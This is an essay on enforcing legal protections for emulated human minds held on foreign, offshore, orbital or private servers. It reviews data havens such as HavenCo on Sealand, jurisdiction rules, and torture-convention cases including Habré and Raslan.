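# Enforcing legal protections for digital persons across borders, on offshore and private servers

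## What would have to be enforced, and why is it hard?

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human, but economists, philosophers and neuroscientists have discussed the prospect for decades, and abuse is a recurring worry. Whoever held a human mind as software could copy it like any other file, run it on a machine nobody else knew about, and treat it however they pleased.

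Laws protecting digital persons would be easier to pass than to enforce when the computer is in a foreign country or an unknown location, when encryption hides its work, or when a private person keeps it in a cellar. This section considers which parts of enforcement would work if such laws existed and protected every digital person, meaning every running emulation of a human mind. There is no human emulation to study, so the evidence has to come from related problems (images of child abuse, hidden web servers, cybercrime treaties, financial blacklists, and the monitoring of large computers) and from the small literature on emulation itself.

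### Scans, runs and the state of the science

A brain scan here means the stored data from which someone can start an emulation of a particular person. A run is one execution of that emulation on a computer. The scan is inert, so any experience an emulation has would occur during a run. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman tentatively hold, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. A single scan can support any number of runs, which all start with the same memories and then diverge.

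*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), defines a simulation as a model that gives the same outputs as the original by any means. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up an answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Chatbots that imitate the dead are simulations in this sense, and a law protecting digital persons would not cover them.

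Today's scanning methods require a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons and people correct its mistakes. Laboratories have finished such wiring diagrams, or connectomes, for a roundworm with about 300 neurons and for the fruit fly. The largest human sample at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of a brain, and reviewers had fully corrected only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, imaging a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel at current speeds. Existing simulations with as many neurons as a human brain do not reproduce any particular person's brain. In one that the survey describes, Lu and colleagues connected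 86 billion simple model neurons according to statistics from brain imaging, and the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

Most of the news in 2026 concerned flies. In March the American startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of a fly's brain, with some 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a simulated body, and that the model's own circuits drove several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that Eon had published only the brain model, based on a 2024 paper, and not yet the new part, the link to the body. The neurobiologist Vladimir Arkhipov objected in Vedomosti's *Ученые создали цифровую копию мозга насекомого* (2026) that the model uses simplified neurons and that a human "digital person" is still very far off. Later papers give a mixed picture of how much behaviour the wiring produces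 unaided. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, some behaviour without training the network, while the subtitle of *The cyborg fly* (2026) says that reflexes survive the move to engineered actuators but coordination needs "stand-ins".

Eon wants to emulate a mouse next, and eventually a human. A mouse brain has over 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, as Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* noted, and a human brain has more than a thousand times as many as a mouse's. A survey by Zanichelli and colleagues puts human emulation at the proof-of-concept stage. One of its five authors, Philip Shiu, holds equity in Eon, according to the disclosures on the survey's companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, so this cautious assessment does not come from Eon's rivals.

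The flies also show, on a small scale, what can happen to a scan once strangers have it. In 2026 researchers released the complete wiring diagram of a male fly's central nervous system, about 166,700 neurons, for anyone to use. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) recounts how developers quickly used it to play Doom and Minecraft, parallel park and trade Bitcoin. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes fitting a connectome of that size on one reprogrammable chip. The games are poor evidence about fly minds, because the developers chose what each neural output would control. But they do show how quickly people can start many runs from one dataset, and nobody keeps a register of those runs.

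A human scan would be harder to move, though perhaps not by much. The raw microscope images would stay where they were, because Zanichelli and colleagues estimate them at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion terabytes. But a thief would need only the finished map. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that a human brain would take about 100 terabytes at one byte per synapse. That fits on a handful of large hard disks, and a ten-gigabit-per-second line could carry it in about a day. A faithful emulation may well need ten times as much data or more, since one byte is probably too little to describe a synapse.

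### Three prohibitions

The law under discussion forbids anyone to copy a brain scan, or start a run from one, without the consent of the person scanned. It also forbids the torture of a digital person, even in a run that began lawfully. The literature already discusses similar protections. MacAskill and Moorhouse include a right against torture, "especially as a tool for blackmail", among the rights that lawmakers might have to consider for digital people, and Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

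A prosecutor would have to prove something different in each case. Unauthorized copying leaves a file, and finding that file with someone who should not have it is most of the proof. Running a digital person is an activity, so once it stops, only logs, bills and leftover data show that it took place. Torture is even harder to prove, because knowing that a machine is running a human mind is not enough to establish whether that mind is working, resting or in agony. Consent complicates this further, since some people would sincerely choose a gruelling experience.

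### How the problem was first put

The economist Robin Hanson described most of the difficulty more than thirty years ago in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). The essay is mainly about what would happen to wages, population and politics if emulations, which he called uploads, arrived before human-level artificial intelligence, and only a few sentences deal with abuse. Hanson noted that a torturer could torment an upload without leaving any direct physical evidence. He also compared uploads with pirated software, because thieves could make millions more from one stolen copy and force them by torture to work as slaves, out of everyone's sight.

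Hanson also doubted that a ban on uploading would hold. Without a world government or strong agreements among states, he argued, a ban would only delay uploading, because some country would go ahead. Even under a world government, people might upload and copy in secret, using cryptography to avoid detection. He was writing about bans on the technology itself, which he opposed, and only part of his argument applies to bans on abuse. A country may have good economic reasons to permit emulation but much weaker ones to permit torture, so far fewer states might be willing to shelter it. His point about cryptography still applies in full, because people could hide torture without any state's consent.

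Laws against torturing digital persons might be enforced about as well as laws against cybercrime. A government could end online gambling by banning computers, but one that wants to keep the Internet has to accept that some illegal gambling will continue despite regular arrests, seizures and trials. Incomplete enforcement is a fair standard, since no law has ended the torture of biological people either. But each undetected offender could do more harm. The harm an illegal casino does is limited by the number of people who choose to gamble there, while one offender with a single scan could have as many victims as his hardware can run.

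Bostrom and Shulman suggest a different model, the services that protect children from abuse. Digital minds could be "helplessly and invisibly created, imprisoned, severely mistreated", copied or murdered, all within a computer, so they think society may need an analogue of these services that would also monitor privately owned computers. The two cases are similar in that an abused child often cannot complain and the abuse happens in private. But child protection depends heavily on teachers, doctors and neighbours who see the child from time to time, and a digital person on a private machine has no such outside observers.

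### A stolen scan, step by step

Suppose a woman with a terminal illness agrees that a clinic, in a country that has enacted all three prohibitions, may scan her brain after her death and start one run. An employee copies the scan and sells it, and the buyer starts a run on a rented server in a country whose law does not forbid it. The copy wakes up with the clinic as her last memory. The buyer wants free labour from her and hurts her when she refuses. To help her, the authorities would have to do roughly the following.

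1. Detect the offence. The clinic may notice a large transfer in its logs, or a customer may wonder who is doing the buyer's work. Otherwise nobody knows that there is anything to investigate.
2. Locate the machine, which may be several machines, or a different one each week.
3. Identify the operator. The employee who took the scan, the buyer who started the run and the company that owns the server are three different parties, and the company may know nothing.
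4. Establish jurisdiction. The clinic's country can try its own employee for the copying. The run took place on foreign soil, where it was legal.
5. Obtain evidence that a court will accept, such as disk contents, logs and payment records, with help from officials in whose country no crime has happened.
6. Stop the run.
7. Deter other people from doing the same, which depends on how often the earlier steps succeed and on what follows when they do.

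Investigators need not take these steps in order. An undercover purchase might reveal the operator before anyone knows where the server is. Partial success also has some value, since a hosting company might shut down a run even if no court ever tries a case.

Police can shut down an illegal web shop by cutting the power, but doing the same to a server running a digital person may destroy her, or at least everything she has lived through since the theft. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a digital mind can survive a move from one computer to another, which suggests it would be better to pause the run, save its state and restart it somewhere safe with her agreement. That requires technical access to a working machine, and operators seldom cooperate at the start of a raid. Rescuing one run also doesn't remove other copies of the scan. If the buyer kept a spare on a disk, he can start another run,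 and the woman in it will know nothing of the first raid.

Delay could harm victims more than in other crimes. Hanson imagined uploads running about 260 times faster than a human brain. At that speed, a victim would experience a thirty-day wait for an official reply as more than twenty-one years. Lu and colleagues' human-scale simulation ran far slower than real time, so the first digital persons might experience less time than the calendar shows, and delay might harm them less.

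### Four places to run it

The buyer in the example chose a commercial host in a lax state. Enforcers have more to work with here than in any other setting, because the company has a name, an address, a bank account and suppliers. They may be able to find the machine in an afternoon. But either no law applies there, or the government doesn't care to apply it. The extreme case is bulletproof hosting, in which commercial hosts knowingly ignore complaints and police requests.

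He could instead run the server as a hidden service on the Tor network, which lets people reach a site while concealing where its server is. The server might be in a country with strict laws and police willing to enforce them, but they can't act because they don't know it is in their jurisdiction. It still has a network connection and exchanges data with somebody.

A third option is to rent computing capacity from a law-abiding cloud company and encrypt the job. The police can identify the company, it would willingly help, and a court order would easily reach it, but it may be unable to tell what its customer is running. The difficulty is almost entirely in detecting the violation and gathering evidence, so treaties and sanctions would do little for this victim.

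The last setting is a private server, a computer that its user owns, operates and keeps off any network. Investigators would have no hosting company to question and no network traffic to trace. They would have to rely on evidence of what the operator did in the physical world, such as buying hardware, using electricity, getting the scan from somebody and possibly talking about it.

The offender's motive partly determines which of these he can use. Someone who forces digital persons to work has to sell what they produce, and a blackmailer has to contact his target. Both need a channel to the outside, and both leave traces in payments or messages. A sadist doesn't have to do either, so he can use the disconnected machine without inconvenience.

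### What ordinary crime supplies and this one would not

When someone copies a person's scan from a clinic and runs it without her consent, the usual signs of theft, kidnapping and abuse are absent. The clinic still has its scan, so an inventory would find nothing missing. Neighbours hear no screams, and no doctor sees an injury. A kidnapped person is normally missed at work or at home, but nobody expects the copy anywhere. Her family has buried her, and the run she consented to is continuing as planned, so nobody has reason to think she is missing.

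Above all, the victim in this case cannot report the crime. Some victims of ordinary crime also stay silent, out of fear, youth or dependence, but they can physically move around, and many eventually speak. The stolen copy has only the inputs and outputs that her operator gives her, so she cannot slip away, and she may not know what country she is in or what year it is. The lawful run could complain on her behalf, but it shares no sensations with her and would have to learn of the theft the way anyone else would.

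Even rescuing an upload might not produce a witness. Hanson mentions that unscrupulous investors could reshape an upload's values by combining torture with experiments that restart from identical starting points. The same ability to restart would let a buyer restore an upload after each session of abuse to the state in which she first woke. If police then reached the server and questioned her, she would sincerely tell them she had just arrived, because she would remember none of the abuse.

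## Can a server be placed beyond the reach of the law?

The buyer of the stolen scan rented his server in a country that had not outlawed what he did with it. In 2000 a start-up called HavenCo began selling something more ambitious, space on servers that it said no other country's courts could reach. It was the best-known attempt at a data haven, a place or technical arrangement that keeps data out of reach of other countries' law. In *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann reconstructed HavenCo's history from company documents, British government files and the founders' post-mortems.

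### HavenCo on Sealand

HavenCo's servers stood on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform on two concrete legs, seven miles off the British coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a principality. In 1968 a British court acquitted him on firearms charges because, in the judge's reading, the Firearms Act applied only within British territory, which then ended three miles from shore. Parliament could have made the Act apply to British subjects anywhere in the world, so the ruling did not establish Sealand's independence, though Sealand's supporters have cited it as proof ever since.

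The founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, first considered the Caribbean island of Anguilla, where Hastings was working on online gambling. They gave up on it because gambling and pornography were illegal there and a court could shut a company down. The Bates family would let them have more or less the internet law they wanted.

HavenCo offered to host online casinos, pornography and company records that no subpoena could reach. It said it would fill the machine rooms with nitrogen, so intruders would need scuba gear, and keep four armed guards on duty. It hoped to eventually keep customers' data encrypted even while a program was using it, so that its own staff couldn't tell what the machines were doing. If attackers got in anyway, the staff would switch off the server, possibly destroy it, and refund the customer.

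Even HavenCo banned spam, hacking, child pornography and the laundering of drug money. Grimmelmann points out that if the founders' plans for encryption and anonymous payment had worked, the company could not have enforced these rules, because it would not have known what its customers were hosting. A haven that sincerely refused to host the torture of digital persons would have the same problem.

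HavenCo built very little of this. There was no nitrogen, and the rooms closed to visitors were almost empty. The fibre-optic link to England came late, and its provider then went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which took HavenCo offline for two months. The satellite link it used instead carried 128 kilobits per second. At that speed, a 100-terabyte brain scan would have taken nearly two hundred years to arrive, though a customer could have sent disks by boat. The business plan projected revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. HavenCo found about ten customers, most of them gambling sites, and charged them roughly ten times the price of comparable hosting on land.

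It had also promised Sealand large cash payments on a fixed schedule, expecting profits that never came. Roy's son Michael did not insist on the payments until late 2001, when an adviser to the family began to interfere in running the company. In May 2002 an entrepreneur proposed streaming films from legally bought DVDs, with each disc available to one viewer at a time. The family turned him down, fearing that the United States would put pressure on Britain, which would then put pressure on Sealand. Lackey decided to leave, and that November the family agreed to take over the company and pay its debts. Lackey says the family broke the agreement within days, locked him out, kept his computers and never paid the $220,000 they owed him. Michael Bates disputes this and says that he too got almost nothing for his work. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

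### What a haven needs from everyone else

Before Grimmelmann, legal scholars had mostly used HavenCo to make a point about intermediaries. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu stressed that governments can put pressure on a haven's banks, and Jonathan Zittrain stressed that they can put pressure on its internet providers. Zittrain added that the customers still live in countries whose courts can reach them. If a company keeps its email on Sealand so that it can tell a court it has none on the premises, the judge will order the company to fetch it and can jail people for contempt until they do. A court could similarly order a resident who controls a run on a foreign server to pause it and hand over the saved state, but the court would first have to learn that the run existed.

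HavenCo's customers mostly found that hosting their servers offshore did not put them beyond the reach of the law. Gambling sites that wanted to take payments in a country had to incorporate there, and they then usually bought hosting there too. One customer, which sold unauthorized accelerators for IBM minicomputers, settled a lawsuit with IBM.

Another weakness was Sealand's dependence on others for supplies and protection. Equipment reached the platform by inflatable boat, and *Sealand* (2012), a blog post by a long-standing sceptic, described the principality as powerless against restrictions on the delivery of "fuel, pizza, Red Bull" and other necessities. When the platform caught fire in 2006, a British helicopter and firefighting tug came to help. Sealand's chief of security had said in 2001 that Britain would keep foreign powers and terrorists away.

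Grimmelmann adds that a haven also needs protection from its host. When the Bateses and Lackey fell out, the platform had no independent court to hear the dispute. Lackey could have sued elsewhere, but a foreign court would probably have ruled against Sealand's sovereignty, and without that sovereignty HavenCo offered only expensive server hosting. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had "too little" law. Fixing the problem would require reliable courts, officials and a population that supports them, and the result would be close to an ordinary state. Other governments can negotiate with a state like that or put financial pressure on it.

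But an untrustworthy host does not help stolen scans, because if it seizes its customer's servers, it also gets the people on them and may keep running them.

I doubt HavenCo's collapse tells us much about what governments can do, because none of them ever had to shut it down. Nobody raided or blockaded the platform, and the dot-com crash did more damage to its connections than any state did. Grimmelmann, in the blog post *And We Are Live at Ars Technica* (2012), called the failure "overdetermined". A better-run haven might have lasted long enough to provoke a government, but it would still have needed Britain to tolerate it. Lackey told a conference in 2002 that he would expect the United States to wipe out Sealand within minutes if Osama bin Laden were there.

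Demand was also lower than the founders expected, partly because ordinary countries already disagreed about what to forbid. Sites with hate speech could use American servers, and gambling sites could use European ones. The Tibetan government in exile, a HavenCo client, later moved to a host in Arkansas. Bulletproof hosts, which claim no sovereignty, have since found customers for lawless hosting. If one large country decided that emulations had no rights, abusers could rent servers there and would not need a platform in the North Sea.

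Force would also be a worse remedy against servers that held digital persons than it would have been against HavenCo. The HavenCo founders' last resort was to drop the servers into the sea, which, as Grimmelmann remarks, would have suited any government that only wanted the content offline. An operator hosting digital persons could threaten to do the same, and would effectively be holding them hostage.

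### Platforms, ships and satellites

Sealand's legal position has worsened since 1968. Britain extended its territorial waters to twelve miles in 1987, which put the platform inside them. Moving further out wouldn't have helped much, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands in its exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from shore. American and Italian courts had already upheld action against private island states off Florida and Rimini in the 1960s. A court in Cologne ruled in 1978 that Sealand was not a state, because a man-made platform is not a piece of the earth's surface and Sealand's citizens had no communal life.

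A ship in international waters is instead under the law of its flag state, the state where its owner registered it, as Bloomberg Law's *'Digital Flag State' Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* explains. Owners can choose their flag, and some registries do little vetting. Warships of other states may board a foreign ship on the high seas only on a few grounds, such as suspicion that it is engaged in piracy or slave trading, or that it has no nationality. It is unclear whether holding digital persons would count as slave trading, since the drafters of these rules did not have such a case in mind.

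Several companies are putting computers at sea, mainly to get cooling, electricity and space. Most of these projects raise no new question of jurisdiction. Nir Kshetri, in *AI Companies Look to the Ocean*, describes an underwater centre in Shanghai that began full commercial operation in May 2026, a floating test site near Yokohama, and a four-storey floating centre that Keppel is building in Singapore for 2028. All three are close to the shore of a state that can inspect them. Larger designs are coming under existing shipping rules. The classification society ABS (2026) agreed to review Samsung Heavy Industries' 50-megawatt floating data centre against its own rules and those of the International Maritime Organization. India Seatrade News (2026) reported that no converted cargo ship was yet operating as a data centre.

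Many of these projects will also depend on cables, as HavenCo did. "An offshore data center is only as good as the cables that connect it," a director of the cable developer Kalypso said in BIC Magazine's *Kalypso Offshore plans offshore natural gas-to-AI infrastructure partnership*.

The American start-up Panthalassa has designed a floating data center that needs no cable or mooring. Its Ocean 3 is a 170-foot steel buoy that steers itself through deep ocean swells, makes about 30 kilowatts from the waves, runs graphics processors on board and sends its results by satellite. According to Hindustan Times' *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around in the Pacific*, leaving it unanchored avoids permitting. A fleet of these buoys would avoid two of HavenCo's worst problems, its dependence on fuel deliveries and on a single link to England. The fleet would still need a shipyard, repairs,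 a satellite provider and buyers for the computing that Panthalassa plans to sell, all of which some government could reach. But police would have a hard time getting aboard, and there would be no crew to question.

Orbit is in some ways less lawless than the ocean. No state can own any part of it, but under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. The International Bar Association's *In orbit* applies this rule to data centres. Article VI also requires a state to authorize and supervise private activity in space, and makes that state internationally responsible for it, as Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth* explains. Satellites are also harder to reflag than ships, because the registering state must have launched the object, paid for the launch or provided the launch site.

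JURIST's commentary *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) calls this a "Jurisdictional Mirage", arguing that the treaty's drafters were thinking about hardware and said nothing useful about encrypted data passing through it. Bloomberg Law proposes that regulators read "jurisdiction and control" as covering the data on board as well. I think the gap is smaller than JURIST suggests for the torture of a digital person. The registering state clearly has the power to make law for its satellites, and the question is whether it has used that power. The Bates case raised the same question, and a legislature can settle it by stating in the prohibitions that they apply aboard the country's ships and spacecraft.

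There is little in orbit to regulate so far. Axiom Space launched its first data-centre nodes in January 2026 and Starcloud trained a language model in orbit in late 2025, according to the Atlantic Council, but D Young & Co's *Data in space* found no full-scale commercial data centre operating in space as of 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) describes proposals for more than a million data-centre satellites, all awaiting licences from the US Federal Communications Commission, which environmental and scientific groups petitioned in July to pause the applications. A licensing regulator could demand a way to inspect or halt what customers run. Rescuing a digital person would still be difficult. Nobody can carry a server out of orbit, so the victim's saved state would have to be sent down by radio, either with the operator's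 cooperation or under a licence condition that compelled it.

### A run with no customers

Nearly all of HavenCo's vulnerabilities came from being a business. It had to advertise, and it appeared on the cover of *Wired*. It needed bandwidth to reach its customers' users, who were elsewhere, and banks to receive its customers' payments.

A sadist with a disconnected machine needs none of that. Once he has the scan, he needs only electricity. He also has no staff or partners who might fall out with him and go to the police. HavenCo shows how much trouble partners can cause. By the end, Lackey was adding services without the royal family's knowledge, and after the break he described the whole affair to an audience of hackers.

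Grimmelmann noticed a milder version of this in 2012. HavenCo's founders knew that professional criminals had little reason to pay for a haven, since they could rent a server with a stolen credit card, and later criminals hijacked other people's computers. Ordinary copyright infringers didn't need a haven either, because file-sharing software turned their own machines into hosts, and seven years of lawsuits did little to stop them. A scan that spread that way could end up on any number of private machines, and closing a haven would not remove those copies.

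How soon this becomes a real danger depends on how much hardware a human emulation needs, which nobody knows. If it takes a warehouse full of chips, the operator will need suppliers, a large electricity contract and probably staff, and he will be nearly as exposed as HavenCo was. But a private operator can get by with less hardware than a business that sells the work of digital persons, which has to run them fast enough to compete. A sadist could run one at a hundredth of normal speed on far fewer processors, although the machine would still have to store the whole emulation.

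He also doesn't need to go offshore. If he lives in a country that has enacted the prohibitions, its courts have jurisdiction over him. Its police could reach his house in a few minutes, and no treaty or foreign government would stop them, but they have no reason to suspect him.

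## Which country's courts could try an offence committed on a foreign server?

The buyer of the stolen scan rented a server in a country where running the scan was legal, so that country will not try him, but others might. International law generally accepts five grounds for a state to apply its criminal law to an act. The first four are that the act happened or had effects on the state's territory, that the offender is its national, that the victim is its national, and that the act threatened the state itself. The fifth, universal jurisdiction, covers a few crimes so serious that any state may try them, wherever they were committed and whoever committed them.

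Several states can have jurisdiction over the same act. But none of the five grounds allows a state to send its police into another country, so a court with jurisdiction over the buyer may be unable to try him until he travels abroad.

### Where a run takes place

The clinic's country can try the employee, whatever his nationality, because he copied the scan there. Whether it can try the buyer depends largely on where he was. If he lived in the clinic's country and controlled the run from his flat, he gave every order there, and courts commonly accept jurisdiction when part of an offence happened on their territory. Renting the server abroad would then have gained him little. If he lived in the lax state, prosecutors elsewhere would have to argue that his offence had effects in their own country. The classic precedent is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International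 Justice allowed Turkey to try a French ship's officer for a collision on the high seas because the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship. Later treaties changed the rule for collisions, but states still argue from effects. The main effect of torturing a digital person is her pain, though, which occurs wherever the server is. Courts in the clinic's country would have something to act on if the buyer blackmailed her family or sold her work to customers there, but not if he stayed in the lax state and kept her to himself.

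Territorial jurisdiction is harder to apply when a run has no single location. An operator could split the simulated brain among data centres in four countries. A signal takes about five milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre, while a neuron's pulse lasts about one millisecond, so such a run would probably be slower than real time, though that may not deter someone who wants to torture the digital person. Each of the four countries could claim that part of the offence happened on its soil, or could just as easily say that the pain occurred elsewhere. An operator could also move the whole run to a new country every night, so that each country's prosecutors would have only a few hours of abuse to charge. A legislature could settle the question by treating the offence as committed wherever any of the computation happens, but that would not help if every country the operator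 used were lax.

### Trying a state's own nationals

A state can also try its nationals for what they do abroad. The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) obliges its members to claim this power over torture. The United States uses the same ground to prosecute people who abuse children in other countries. Under section 2423(c) of Title 18 of the US Code, an American citizen or permanent resident commits a federal crime by engaging in "illicit sexual conduct" abroad. The statute defines that conduct by American standards, so it applies even if the other country allows the conduct. Offenders face up to 30 years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Extraterritorial Sexual Exploitation Of Children*. In *Extraterritorial Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the department objects to the phrase "child sex tourism",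 partly because it overlooks offenders who live abroad permanently or travel there on business. A similar law for digital persons would cover an American buyer wherever he lived or rented the server.

Federal statistics combine section 2423(c) with other offences, so it is hard to find out how often prosecutors use it. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, comparing 2004 with 2013, counted it as "child sex trafficking" along with several crimes that can take place entirely within the United States. A table from the US Department of Justice (2023) has one line for all of section 2423, which also covers taking minors across state lines. The three figures on that line are all 177 or lower, compared with 557 to 630 for one of the main child-pornography statutes. Abuse abroad must therefore account for a modest share of these cases, even though hardly anyone disputes that the victims deserve protection,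 and offenders who travel to them leave tickets and border records. Someone who torments a digital person on a foreign server doesn't need to travel, so there would be no such records to use as evidence.

This ground fails if the buyer's own country has not enacted the prohibitions. The buyer can also hide behind a company. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities*, a law article on companies controlled by software, points out that companies can move from one country's rules to another's quickly and easily, and that governments often can't determine who controls the companies they charter.

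### Whose citizen is a copy?

Some states claim jurisdiction when the victim is their national. Under the torture convention, each state may claim jurisdiction on this basis "if that State considers it appropriate".

The woman whose scan the employee stole was a citizen of some country, but she has died, and her copy woke up on a foreign server. Citizenship usually depends on birthplace, parentage or naturalization, and the laws that govern it were not written for copies. The case could depend on the wording of a statute. A 2007 reform of Senegal's criminal procedure gave the country's courts power over offences abroad if the victim "is of Senegalese nationality at the time the acts are committed". If the woman had been Senegalese, a defence lawyer would argue that her nationality ended when she died and that nobody had conferred it on the copy.

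A country could give its courts jurisdiction over offences against a copy whenever the scanned person was a national or the scanning took place in the country. The copy could then have the protection of the criminal law without a vote or a passport. This would be simpler than making every copy a citizen, which would let anyone with a scan create citizens by the thousand. Yampolskiy (2018) warns in *Human Indignity* that software able to reproduce itself would quickly make human votes inconsequential if it had civil rights. The jurisdiction rule would still leave out people whose countries never adopted it, and a thief could choose to steal their scans for that reason.

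States can also punish foreigners for acts abroad that endanger the state itself, such as forging its currency or spying on it. This power might apply if a foreigner bought a scan of an intelligence officer, since he could interrogate one copy after another until he learned what she knew. But the state would be prosecuting him to protect its secrets, so the power would rarely help a copy of a private citizen.

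### The duty to prosecute or extradite

The United Nations Convention against Torture makes universal jurisdiction a duty. Article 5 requires each member to give its courts jurisdiction over a suspect on its territory, even a foreigner accused of torturing other foreigners abroad, unless it extradites him. Under Article 6, the state must immediately begin an inquiry and, if the circumstances warrant it, detain him or otherwise make sure he stays. Under Article 7, it must extradite him or submit the case to its prosecutors, who decide as they would in any other serious case.

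Senegal's treatment of Hissène Habré tested these articles. Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, fled to Dakar after his overthrow and lived there under political asylum. Victims filed a complaint in 2000, but Senegalese courts held they lacked jurisdiction because Senegal had never passed the law that Article 5 requires. Belgium requested his extradition in 2005, but a Dakar court refused to rule on a former head of state's official acts. Senegal changed its law in 2007 but then said it could not afford the trial, and Belgium sued.

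In *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (*Belgium v. Senegal*, 2012), the International Court of Justice found that Senegal had broken the treaty. Senegal should have started an inquiry by 2000 at the latest, and neither its finances nor its own courts' rulings excused the delay. The judges held that a state is obliged to prosecute whether or not anyone requests the suspect's extradition, but can choose to meet that obligation by extraditing the suspect. They also held that each party to the treaty owes this duty to all the others, so Belgium could sue without showing special injury. A special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016.

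The convention's definition of torture excludes the buyer and the sadist because both are private persons. Article 1 limits torture to severe pain inflicted by a public official, or at an official's instigation or with an official's "consent or acquiescence". The buyer hurts the woman to make her work, and coercion is one of the purposes the article lists, but that isn't enough without an official's involvement. If the convention covered him, he would risk arrest in every member state he visited, and a government that ignored him could be taken to the same court.

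Prosecutors might argue that officials of the lax state acquiesced because they knew about the torture and did nothing. The committee that monitors the convention treats knowing failure to stop private torturers as acquiescence. This argument could work against a government that had received detailed complaints about a particular host, but not when nobody knows about the run. Prosecutors would also have to persuade a court that the word "person" in the 1984 convention includes emulations.

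Article 1 allows national laws to go further, so any country could make private torture of digital persons a crime and claim jurisdiction over suspects who turn up there. Other countries would have no treaty duty to do the same. Judge Ronny Abraham, in a separate opinion in the Habré case, wrote that customary international law does not oblige states to prosecute even war crimes or genocide when foreigners commit them abroad against other foreigners. A duty to prosecute the buyer would therefore have to come from a new treaty. If that treaty were interpreted as the old one was in the Habré ruling, each state would have to prosecute only acts committed after it joined.

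### A trial without the country's cooperation

The conviction of Anwar Raslan shows that a court can try torture committed in another country without that country's help. Raslan was head of investigations at Branch 251, a Syrian intelligence unit with its own prison in Damascus. He defected in 2012 and later came to Germany. In January 2022, a court in Koblenz sentenced him to life in prison for his part in 27 murders and 4,000 cases of torture. *Verdict based on principle of universal jurisdiction* (deutschland.de, 2022) reports that German prosecutors called this the first criminal trial anywhere for state torture in Syria.

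The court sat for 108 days and heard around 80 witnesses, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *Inside the Raslan Trial #58*. German police had already spent years collecting evidence on Syria. The court also had an expert's analysis of 26,938 photographs of the dead taken by Syrian military photographers. The judges were strict about testimony. They accepted that one man had suffered severe mistreatment but based no conviction on his account, because it contradicted what he had told the police earlier.

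Most of this evidence depended on survivors leaving Syria and remembering what happened to them. A digital person could not escape like that, and her operator might have erased her memories, so a court would have to rely on logs, recordings and former accomplices.

A court in Koblenz convicted Raslan of crimes against humanity, which under German law must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. A man who holds one victim on a private server does not meet that requirement, but a company that forced thousands of stolen copies to work might, if judges were willing to regard the copies as a population.

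### Should universal jurisdiction cover digital persons?

The best argument for extending universal jurisdiction to offences against digital persons is that a court would not need to decide what nationality a copy has or which country a distributed run was in. A buyer living in a lax state also could not leave without risking prosecution. The judges in the Habré case reasoned that all parties to the torture convention share an interest in denying torturers a refuge, whatever the nationality of those involved and wherever the torture took place. That reasoning applies at least as well to victims whom an operator can move between countries in a day.

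Universal jurisdiction can also cover private individuals, as it did with pirates, the oldest example. The US Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law* lists a statute on "additional jurisdiction in certain trafficking offenses", section 1596, which lets American courts try foreigners who are present in the United States for forced labour abroad. Lawmakers could apply that model to the buyer with almost no changes.

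Whether other countries would accept such trials is much less certain. Nearly every state had outlawed torture domestically before the International Court of Justice called the ban a peremptory norm, one that no treaty can override. Protections for digital persons would begin without that agreement, and a government that doubts digital persons are conscious would see the arrest of its citizen as foreigners imposing their philosophy on him. Like-minded states could first sign a treaty that applied universal jurisdiction only to their own nationals and territories until others joined.

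Existing practice also suggests that states would use universal jurisdiction selectively. TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* counts 34 new cases and 23 convictions in 2025 for international crimes committed abroad. These totals include cases in which the suspect or victim was a national of the prosecuting state, so fewer rested on universal jurisdiction in the strict sense. According to the review, states opened many investigations over Ukraine but took very limited action over Gaza, and such cases have only rarely reached senior leaders, Western soldiers or businesses. A French case against clothing companies over the forced labour of Uyghurs was dismissed. This is discouraging for digital persons, since a business is the most likely operator of a large number of forced runs.

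Immunity would be a smaller problem, because a private buyer has none, but it would matter if a government agency ran the stolen scan. In July 2025 France's highest court held that former officials cannot claim immunity for international crimes by arguing that they acted for their state. It also cancelled an arrest warrant that judges had issued for Bashar al-Assad while he was Syria's president. Judges issued a new one after he had left office. A sitting president who ordered the torture of digital persons could expect similar protection abroad.

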